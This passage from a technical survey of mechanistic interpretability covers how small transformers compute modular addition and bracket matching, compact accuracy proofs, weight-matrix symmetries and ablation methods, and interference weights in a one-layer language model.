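They then edited the weights, replacing the embedding matrix with a version that contained only one circle. In the network with fixed attention, overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and accuracy was zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, overall accuracy rose to 91.4%. In the other network, accuracy after the same kind of edit didn't depend on distance, and it reached 100% with three circles. This is a stronger test than looking at the circles, which are similar in both networks,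 because the two explanations predict different failures.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share of it before they switched. But only 34% of all their one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain most of these.

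### One algorithm or two

Later work makes the distinction between clock and pizza networks less clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained more networks with fixed attention and compared their logits with both formulas. For their main example, which was expected to be a pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%.

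They traced the discrepancy to weaker waves at twice the main frequency. On the twelve-hour clock, 11 and 5 are opposite each other at 30 degrees an hour but land on the same point at 60. The doubled frequency is therefore most useful where the pizza algorithm fails, and adding it makes the final logits look like the clock algorithm's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they played little part in the network's predictions. A researcher who looked only at the complete outputs would have picked the wrong formula for most of the network's computation.

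Two papers from 2025 argue that there's only one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the clock and the pizza as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies identify it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied together all the neurons that contribute to one representation, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways and implement the same algorithm.

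*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also gives a common description, in which trained networks take a majority vote among frequencies. In its account of training, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on each one's initial strength and how well its waves already line up.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks combine evidence from several circles, so one description can cover both. But that description doesn't predict that one of the networks, when it has only one circle left, will fail on pairs of inputs that are certain distances apart. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation at a chosen level of detail, so two networks can share an interpretation at a coarse level and have different ones at a finer level.

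### Proofs as a stricter test

Interventions test only the changes someone has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that an explanation also help prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

A proof of a network's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network is understood. For a small network trained on addition modulo 113, running all 12,769 inputs proves the exact accuracy without any understanding, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how little computation its proof needs and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real accuracy.

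They used a simpler network, with one attention head and no MLP, that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends mostly to large numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume the value that would hurt accuracy most. This is a much harsher ablation than substituting an average or a value from another input.

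The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separating where the head attends from what it copies | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| A more detailed explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with cruder estimates of how the parts add up | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Separating the head's two jobs reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The more detailed explanation reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some other proofs of similar length also approximate the head's attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Their guarantees tended to be tighter for networks closer to this pattern, even when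 the proof took the same amount of computation.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up in the worst case. Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee can therefore come from either a wrong explanation or the difficulty of bounding noise.

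Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the part of the addition network that earlier work had treated as a black box, the MLP. They found that each neuron responds to a wave with some starting angle φ and contributes to the answers a wave with nearly twice that angle. If there were infinitely many neurons, with their angles spread evenly round the circle, their sum would be an integral:

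∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the full circle. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The right-hand side is the score the network has to compute. A real network has finitely many neurons, so each one acts like a rectangle in a rough estimate of the area under a curve.

This explanation lets a researcher calculate an upper bound on the error by checking each neuron's angle and weight once, without running the network on every input. For the four main frequencies of one network, the bound was 48% to 70% of the quantity being computed, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if the curve were as steep as possible everywhere and no errors cancelled. It also covers only how well this layer approximates the integral, so it doesn't prove that the network answers correctly.

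Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. They ran the error calculations only on these 100, and the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. All 151 had fixed attention, so the proof doesn't cover the original network's MLP, which receives some of its products from attention.

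*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, whereas intervention scores usually favor accuracy alone. A list of every input and its output would predict the network's behavior perfectly without explaining it, and this flaw would show up only in the amount of computation needed to check the list.

### Knowing the mathematics in advance

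All of these results rely on splitting the weights into the right kind of waves. For addition, the right waves follow from the mathematics, because repeatedly adding 1 goes round a circle. Multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a network that multiplies contained all frequencies at roughly equal strength, and didn't attempt to write out the network's full algorithm.

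*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to using a transform designed for addition. With a prime modulus, all the nonzero numbers are powers of a single number, so multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the embedding matrix again contains only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a clock. A researcher who didn't know about the exponents could have concluded from the same weights that the network had no simple algorithm.

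Other operations need different mathematics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies networks that learn group operations such as combining permutations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a theory of which patterns to look for.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that, even for addition, existing theory assumes that waves are relevant. Waves can represent the task, but that doesn't explain why training produces them. The paper tries to derive them from the training data for a two-layer network, and suggests that the same approach can predict weight structure for other tasks, such as XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is true). If this worked for tasks that people can't already solve on paper, researchers could decide what to look for before examining the network's weights.

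## What one weight matrix can show: bracket languages and interchangeable matrices

A program that checks brackets usually keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to a list and removing the latest one when the matching closing bracket arrives. People therefore know to look for something like a stack in the attention of a transformer trained on bracket languages. But *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that small transformers can solve the task with many attention patterns that look nothing like a stack. Myopic methods are those that examine one part of a network without the rest.

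### Brackets that cancel out

Their networks read strings such as `[()]` and predict the next token. Brackets must nest properly, so `([)]` isn't allowed, and nesting depth has a fixed limit. Redwood Research's classifier handled one type of bracket and could rely on a running count. Counting isn't enough with two types, because the prefixes `[(` and `([` contain the same brackets, but the next closing bracket must be `)` after `[(` and `]` after `([`. The network has to keep track of the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

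In a stack-like solution, a head attends only to that bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang reported heads of this kind in 2020. Wen and colleagues looked for other solutions in two-layer transformers whose first layer passes only the type and depth of each bracket to the second. The second layer should then be easy to interpret, because it receives little beyond what the task requires.

Suppose a head in the second layer attends equally to everything in `[()`. It adds up the values of the three brackets, and a normalisation step then rescales the sum, so only its direction matters. Let u be the value of `[` and v the value of `(`. If the value of `)` is −v, the matched pair cancels, leaving u + v − v = u, and the MLP can read the type of the open bracket from u. When several brackets are open, the sum includes the value of each, and the MLP has to pick out the deepest.

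The head can also attend unequally. If it gives `(` twice the weight of `)`, the pair cancels when the value of `)` is −2v. But W_V gives each bracket only one value, so the ratio of 2 has to hold at every position where the head needs the pair to cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. If s(x, y) is the attention score that the query at bracket x gives to bracket y, then for each matching pair

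s(x, opening bracket) − s(x, closing bracket)

has to be the same for every closing bracket x that leaves something open.

They prove that a network of this kind must satisfy the condition to make the best possible predictions at every length, provided every bracket contributes something to the sum. This is because residues add up in a long string. If each matched pair left a residue of 0.1v, a hundred pairs would leave 10v and drown out u. They also prove that balance is enough in a network whose first-layer vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and whose second layer has a six-layer MLP. This MLP is much deeper than those in normal transformers, and it does most of the computation.

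Uniform attention satisfies the condition, so a network can generate these languages with W_Q and W_K set to zero. The network needs a start token, because `[` and `[[` would otherwise have the same average. Wen and colleagues trained networks with uniform attention, and these predicted brackets with more than 99% accuracy. Nobody could learn anything about brackets from the attention patterns of these networks.

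Another theorem covers networks that are only close to optimal on strings of a limited length, N. If the MLP doesn't respond too abruptly to small changes, a matched pair may leave a residue whose relative size is at most a constant divided by N. The theorem requires an extremely small loss. With the experiments' settings, the permitted loss falls by a factor of 16 for every extra token. N also has to be more than eight times the depth limit, or more than 32 tokens here, but the training strings had fewer than 28. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the networks that Wen and colleagues trained.

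### What training finds

Those networks had two layers with one head each and learned two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All of them predicted the final closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Their attention patterns mostly didn't look like stacks and varied with the random starting point, the learning rate and the way the first layer encoded the brackets.

Wen and colleagues measured the differences by running pairs of networks on the same 16-bracket string and adding up the squared differences between their attention shares. They averaged the result over networks trained from 40 starting points.

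| Networks compared | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to give only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Ordinary networks differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. But when the first layer was fixed, training led to similar patterns from different starting points, even though the balance condition allows many others. Even when many solutions exist, training may not find them all equally often.

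The balance condition was more informative than the attention patterns. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks that were closer to balance tended to be more accurate. Networks came closer to balance, and became more accurate on long strings, when training penalized them for changing a prediction after matched brackets were added to the front of the string. Balance is not a property of any single matrix, because checking it requires the first layer's vectors as well as W_Q and W_K, and the pairs cancel only if W_V fits them too.

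A simple attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network that copied its input with more than 90% accuracy. Its attention head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which wouldn't help it copy opening ones. But the residual stream carries each token to the output, so the network could copy without using attention. Ablating the head would test this directly.

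### One matrix in two different networks

Wen and colleagues also prove that if a large transformer has random weights, setting some of them to zero can very probably make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. The large transformer needs four times as many layers as the smaller one and has to be wider.

For any matrix in the large transformer, there are very probably two ways of setting weights to zero that produce networks with the same version of that matrix but different target functions to approximate. One network could match brackets while the other does something unrelated. This is possible because the matrix can sit in a layer that only passes its input along, while other layers compute the target function.

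Someone who reads only that matrix can't tell which network it came from. But the theorem concerns networks made by deleting random weights, not trained ones, and it doesn't show that a matrix central to a trained network's computation could belong just as well to any other network. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that explains how the parts of a particular network fit together.

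### Different matrices with the same scores

Two networks can also compute exactly the same thing with different matrices. Write the vector at each position as a row x, so that its query is xW_Q and its key is xW_K. The attention score between positions i and j, before any scaling, is

(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

Choose any invertible matrix M. Replace W_Q by W_Q M, and W_K by W_K M^(−T), where M^(−T) is the transpose of M's inverse. The score becomes

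x_i W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

M and its inverse cancel, so every attention score stays the same. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If M has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the query becomes (4, 2), the key becomes (1.5, −0.5), and the score is 6 − 1 = 5. If a head also adds biases to its queries and keys, *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the biases have to change in the same way. W_V and W_O can also be changed together in a similar way without changing the head's output.

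Queries and keys in GPT-2 Small have 64 numbers each, so M has 4,096 entries that someone could choose almost freely. An individual entry of W_Q therefore means little by itself. The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O don't change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that these changes of matrices, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that preserve what an ordinary attention layer computes. The proof assumes that no matrix has redundant dimensions and that no two heads have the same query–key product, which is true of nearly all possible weights. A researcher comparing two heads should therefore compare their products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. Virtual weights, which measure connections between interpretable units, are products of this kind.

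Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts M. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. This rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so M cancels only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Tran and colleagues show that M must then split the numbers into pairs and can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 64 numbers, M has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Older encodings that add position information to the input don't restrict M, and RoPE doesn't affect W_V and W_O.

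*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that, even with RoPE, multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by the same constant leaves the attention scores unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that when several query heads share one key matrix, as they do in some models, they must all use the same constant.

Normalising the residual stream doesn't interfere with this exchange, because it happens before the model computes queries and keys. It does restrict changes to the stream itself. RMSNorm, a common method, divides each vector by a measure of its length. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotating the stream before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, as long as RMSNorm uses the same gain for every coordinate. Stretching a single coordinate would change the vector's length and therefore the result. Some models also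 normalise the queries and keys, and in those models an overall rescaling of W_Q has no effect.

### Why a transplant can fail

A matrix from one network might not work in another, even if both networks use the same algorithm. Suppose an attention head's vectors each have one number, so that W_Q and W_K are single weights. These weights are 2 and 3 in network A, and 20 and 0.3 in network B. Both networks compute the same attention scores, because the scores depend on the product of the two weights, which is 6 in each. But replacing A's W_Q with B's would make A's product 60.

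| Query weight | Key weight | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, from A | 3, from A | 6 x_i x_j |
| 20, from B | 0.3, from B | 6 x_i x_j |
| 20, from B | 3, from A | 60 x_i x_j |
| 2, from A | 0.3, from B | 0.6 x_i x_j |

A and B give identical scores on every input, but moving the 20 into A multiplies A's scores by ten. If x_i is 0.1 and the head attends to two positions with the values 1 and 0, the transplant changes A's attention to them from 65% and 35% to 99.8% and 0.2%. This could ruin A's output even though the two networks do the same thing. Moving both of B's weights together would leave A's scores unchanged.

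The same difference in scale affects other tests. Adding 0.1 to the query weight changes the score from 6 to 6.3 in A, but only to 6.03 in B. *Same Function, Different Gradients* warns that rankings based on gradients can change for this reason. The score is more sensitive to the query weight than to the key weight in A, but less sensitive to it in B.

Networks that start from different random weights are likely to differ in their coordinates as well as their scales. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. All three were nearly as accurate as possible, but their weights had almost no similarity. In each network, three directions out of 64 were enough for the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These directions were nearly at right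 angles from one network to another, but the information in them matched almost perfectly after a change of coordinates, with an average correlation of about 0.99.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) describes a transplant of layers between models that failed until the donor's embeddings were copied too. The donor had the same design as GPT-2 Small and was trained on children's stories. The four receivers were trained on Python, C, assembly or machine code. Parra measured how well each model's activations predicted brain activity in people reading sentences. Copying all twelve of the donor's layers into a receiver, but keeping the receiver's embeddings, gave a correlation of about 0.07 for three receivers and −0.01 for the other. Copying the donor's embeddings and only its first four layers brought every receiver to the donor's correlation of 0.114.

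The donor's layers could work, but only on inputs in the form they were trained on. Parra says that unless researchers also train a "stitch", a map from the receiver's coordinates to the donor's, they can't tell whether a transplant failed because of incompatible representations or missing information. The stitch has to be simple, or it might do the missing computation itself, as the flexible maps did with untrained networks. Weight Patching largely avoids the problem because its two models are closely related.

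### Two matrices that supply the same signal

Removing a matrix from its own network avoids the question of coordinates, but it can miss the matrix's contribution when another matrix supplies the same signal. Suppose two matrices each add a signal of 1, and the network gives the right output whenever the total is at least 1. Removing either matrix alone leaves a total of 1, so the output is still right.

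| Matrices removed | Total signal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | Right |
| Either one | 1 | Right |
| Both | 0 | Wrong |

Someone who removes the matrices one at a time will conclude that neither matters, because either one is enough on its own. The remaining matrix does exactly what it did before, unlike in self-repair, where the remaining components change their behavior to compensate.

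Removing both matrices reveals the dependence, but the researcher has to know which two to remove. A model with 30 layers and seven matrices per layer has 210 matrices and 21,945 possible pairs, and three or more matrices might supply the same signal.

Training can create this kind of redundancy. Schiffman also trained transformers on modular addition and kept training them long after they had learned it. The number of directions that were enough for the task stayed about the same, but the number he had to remove to reduce performance to chance kept growing. He attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 add half as much to the penalty as one weight of 1, so spreading a computation over many routes lowers the penalty. When he switched off weight decay after the network had learned the task, the redundancy stayed much lower.

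How important a component appears also depends on whether the rest of the network can adapt. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier findings about attention heads. When researchers disabled heads without changing anything else, the most important ones were mostly hard to interpret. When other researchers pruned heads gradually while the rest of the network kept training, most of the remaining heads had recognisable roles. Wen and colleagues suspect that the findings differ because the experiments measure two kinds of importance. Pruning with retraining comes closer to measuring what the task requires, but the remaining heads may no longer do what they did in the original network.

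### What goes missing with a matrix

Even if a matrix has no substitute and removing it breaks the network, the damage may not come from losing the function the researcher attributed to it.

In an attention head without biases, setting W_Q to zero makes every attention score zero. The head then attends equally to every unmasked position and still moves information through W_V and W_O. Setting W_V or W_O to zero instead removes everything the head contributes, on every input.

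Removing a matrix also changes the range of values that later layers receive. Suppose a matrix outputs 4 for round brackets and 6 for square ones, and a later neuron subtracts 3 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The neuron normally outputs 1 or 3. Setting the matrix to zero makes the neuron output 0 for both types, a value that later layers never received in training. If the network then fails, the cause might be the loss of the difference between the brackets or the loss of the constant part they share. Replacing the matrix's output with its average, 5, removes only the difference, because the neuron then outputs 2 for both types.

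Multiplying a matrix by a constant is less disruptive, because it keeps the proportions between the entries. But reductions to several matrices compound. Halving every matrix in an attention layer cuts the attention scores to a quarter, because they depend on the product of W_Q and W_K. It also cuts the vectors each head moves to a quarter of their size, because they depend on the product of W_V and W_O.

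Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, rescaled nine layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. These layers had seemed unimportant when he replaced them one at a time with the average of their neighbours. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 22.6 to 27.0 when he multiplied the weights by 0.9, to 928 at 0.7 and to more than 86,000 at 0.5. The experiment used only ten test sentences, and the rise reported for the mildest edit is larger in the written summary than in the table. Still, we would expect this contrast between replacing single layers and weakening all nine if the layers' functions partly overlap.

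Removing a low-rank part of a matrix is more selective than removing the whole matrix, so it tests a narrower claim. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, and the input directions are all at right angles to each other. Suppose a matrix turns (a, b) into (2a, b), and a researcher removes the piece that acts on the first number. The matrix then turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) instead of (2, 1), but it leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Removing a piece still affects every input with a component in that piece's input direction.

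### Removing a predicted component

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) first derived what one component of each matrix in a small language model should be, then removed that component. The model has three attention layers and no MLPs, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Each layer has a single matrix in place of W_Q and W_K, so there is no M to choose.

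Their theory predicts the weights from statistics of the text, based on how the first steps of training change each matrix. The output matrix, for example, should mostly record which words tend to follow which, such as "truck" after "red". After 100 passes through the data, every matrix still had a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same pattern) above 0.7 with its predicted form.

If W is the learned matrix and T its predicted form, removing the predicted component gives

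W′ = W − (⟨W, T⟩ / ⟨T, T⟩) T

where ⟨W, T⟩ means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Im and colleagues did this to one matrix at a time.

| Matrix edited | Loss for layers 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 for the whole model |
| Attention matrix | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value matrix | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 for the whole model |

A model that gave all 3,000 words equal probability would have a loss of about 8.01, so removing this part of the output matrix makes the model worse than one that has learned nothing. The order of the effects also agrees with the theory, in which the output matrix changes most in early training and the attention matrices least.

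This is good evidence that the model relies on the components in its output and value matrices, but weaker evidence that the components do what the theory claims. A cosine similarity above 0.7 means that each component accounts for roughly half or more of its matrix's squared entries, and removing that much of a matrix may do damage whatever the removed part contains. The losses are also averages over all the text. A sharper test would check whether editing the output matrix hurts predictions like "truck" after "red" more than predictions that depend on earlier words. The tiny effects in the attention matrices don't show that their components are useless, since the other two layers still had theirs.

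The experiment has no random control. A fair one would subtract a random matrix as large as the part Im and colleagues removed. Removing the component along one random direction would change almost nothing, because the matrix has nine million entries. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) controlled for size in small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Resetting attention heads to random weights changed how different the heads became in later training, but shrinking the weights to a matched size did not. This suggests that the pattern of the heads' weights mattered, not just their size, though the comparison had only ten pairs of runs.

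### Choosing an edit

| Edit | What a clear result supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Set the matrix to zero | The network needs something the matrix supplies | The damage may come from another job or a lost constant. A second route can hide the effect. |
| Multiply it by a constant | The output depends on how strong the matrix's contribution is | Reductions in several matrices multiply |
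| Remove a low-rank part | The network needs the directions that this part handles | The part may be large or have several uses |
| Add a random matrix of equal size | A targeted edit does more than general damage, if its effect is larger | The same size can mean a large change in W_Q and a small one in W_K |
| Copy the matrix from another network | The donor's matrix can do the job, if the receiver fails with zeros in its place | A failure may come from different scales or coordinates |

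Even a well-chosen edit can produce a result that fits more than one explanation. Suppose someone claims that W_Q in a bracket network makes the head find the last unmatched bracket. Setting W_Q to zero makes attention uniform, and accuracy collapses. We would expect this if the claim were true, but also if the head instead gave `(` twice the weight of `)`, with values v and −2v, so that each pair cancelled. Under uniform attention, each pair would leave v − 2v = −v, and these remainders would add up.

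An activation edit can distinguish between the two explanations. In `[(`, both brackets are open. A researcher could replace the value that the head takes from the outer `[` and measure what the head sends to the MLP. This output should hardly change if the head attends only to the last unmatched bracket, but it should change if the head adds up all the open brackets, even though the network still predicts `)`.

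## Single connections in a one-layer language model

A single entry of W_Q means little by itself, but a connection between two recognisable things, such as two tokens, has a clearer meaning. The dot product of the current token's embedding vector and a possible next token's unembedding vector is the amount that the current token directly adds to that next token's logit. This number, called a virtual weight, is the same in every sentence, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change it.

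Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to use all of a one-layer transformer's virtual weights to read the model like a program's source code. They found that some of the large virtual weights do nothing useful, and that some make the model's predictions worse.

### More features than dimensions

These useless connections come from superposition. A feature is something a network represents, such as "this text is French", and it often has its own direction in the activations. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and those that aren't interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps between directions as the harmful ones, because activating one feature then seems to activate the other.

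Suppose a network has to copy the values of three features, but can only pass them through two dimensions. It can space the features' directions evenly round a circle:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The network writes each feature along its direction and reads it back along the same direction, so the virtual weight from a feature to itself is 1. The weight from any feature to each of the others is −0.5. At the end, the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

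| Input | After the two dimensions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The weights of −0.5 never help. They do no harm when one feature is active, and they halve the output when two are. But if the directions were at right angles, the network could copy only two of the three features. When features rarely occur together, superposition causes less error than leaving one feature out.

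### A toy model where the right connections are known

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a larger network of this kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active in about 2% of inputs. The task was again to copy the features, so the researchers knew that only the connection from each feature to itself should matter.

They considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight. Under the second, a whole virtual weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, it contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is useful under the second. Turner and colleagues later adopted the second definition.

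When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. We would expect this if interference depends on how each network happens to arrange its features.

In a second toy model, the network had to reproduce a random set of connections between 128 features using only 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't have separated them. Olah and colleagues present these results in an informal note, with low confidence. They add that interference weights are real connections, which might help to explain adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail).

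### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner and colleagues studied a language model with a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out normalisation, so the effect of each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

Readers can already interpret tokens and positions, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore described the MLP with a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has 4,096 features, and its training penalised activity so that few would be active at once. The researchers add the transcoder's prediction error back at the end, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original.

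| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Logit | 83.9 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Feature | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Another token or position, setting a head's attention | 104.9 million |

The original model has only 2.9 million parameters, so these 331 million weights can't all vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits come from two matrices with 2.1 million numbers in total. Training that strengthens one useful connection will usually change many others.

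### Completing "ACETYLCHOLINE"

The training text includes some academic titles in capital letters. In one, the model predicts the final "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, but none ranks "E" first.

| Path | Continuation it raises most |
|---|---|
| Direct, from the current token and its position | " Mrs" |
| Attention | "ely" |
| MLP | "ATION" |

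The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The tokens that score highest on the individual paths don't make much sense. Even the most plausible, "ATION", would produce "ACETYLCHOLINATION", which is not a real technical term.

The direct path combines the effects of the token and its position. For the token "IN" alone, the largest virtual weight goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The other paths lower the score of "utions" enough that the model doesn't predict it. Someone who looked only at the size of the weights might assume that the model has learned some context in which "utions" follows "IN".

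### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities change when someone removes it. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and let p be the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. Then

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)

where Var_p is the variance with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit wouldn't change the probabilities. It is a second-order approximation, based on a matrix called the Fisher information, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss −ln(p).

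Suppose the next token can only be "E", "T" or "utions", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. One virtual weight adds 1 to the logit of "E", so a is (1, 0, 0). Under these probabilities, a has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so the effectiveness is 0.12. For a weight w that affects only the logit of a token with probability p, the effectiveness simplifies to ½w²p(1 − p).

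| Connection | Weight | Probability of the target | Effectiveness | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "IN" to "E" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.123 |
| "IN" to "utions" | 3 | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 |

The connection to "utions" is three times as large but less than a twentieth as effective, because "utions" was never a likely continuation. The approximation is close to the exact value for the smaller weight but more than twice the exact value for the larger one.

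A connection's helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing it. Removing the connection to "E" lowers that token's probability from 0.6 to 0.36. If "E" is the right answer, the loss rises by 0.52. Otherwise, it falls by 0.48, because the other tokens become more likely. If "E" is right 60% of the time, the helpfulness is 0.6 × 0.52 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.12. If "E" is right only 40% of the time, the helpfulness is about −0.08, so removing the connection lowers the average loss. The effectiveness is 0.12 in both cases, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not on the right answers.

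Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is a more direct test, but it takes far more computation for weights that don't lead straight to a logit. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding out whether its average effect is positive also takes a lot of text. They therefore measured helpfulness only for their examples and for random samples of weights.

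In the real model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". It is also harmful, because "utions" is never the right answer. The most effective connection is to "T" and the second is to "E". The rest of the top few are also to plausible continuations in capital letters.

This is good evidence of interference inside a trained language model, and Turner and colleagues believe it's the first example confirmed by measuring the effect on the training loss. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it.

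### Large weights that are useful, and small ones that matter more

For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the raw weights are a good indication of which connections matter. Its largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, which the model outputs as several tokens. Its strongest negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list, and the large weights help the model's predictions.

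Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Many of its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the effective ones, so effectiveness can't replace helpfulness as a test of whether a particular connection is useful.

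A third feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of computer code where one declaration follows another. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token is small, and the weights from other white-space tokens are strongly negative. Someone reading these weights might conclude that the feature tracks position.

But information about position reaches the feature by two paths, one direct and one through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both contributions in 271 passages and found that they nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, and their sum supplies at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

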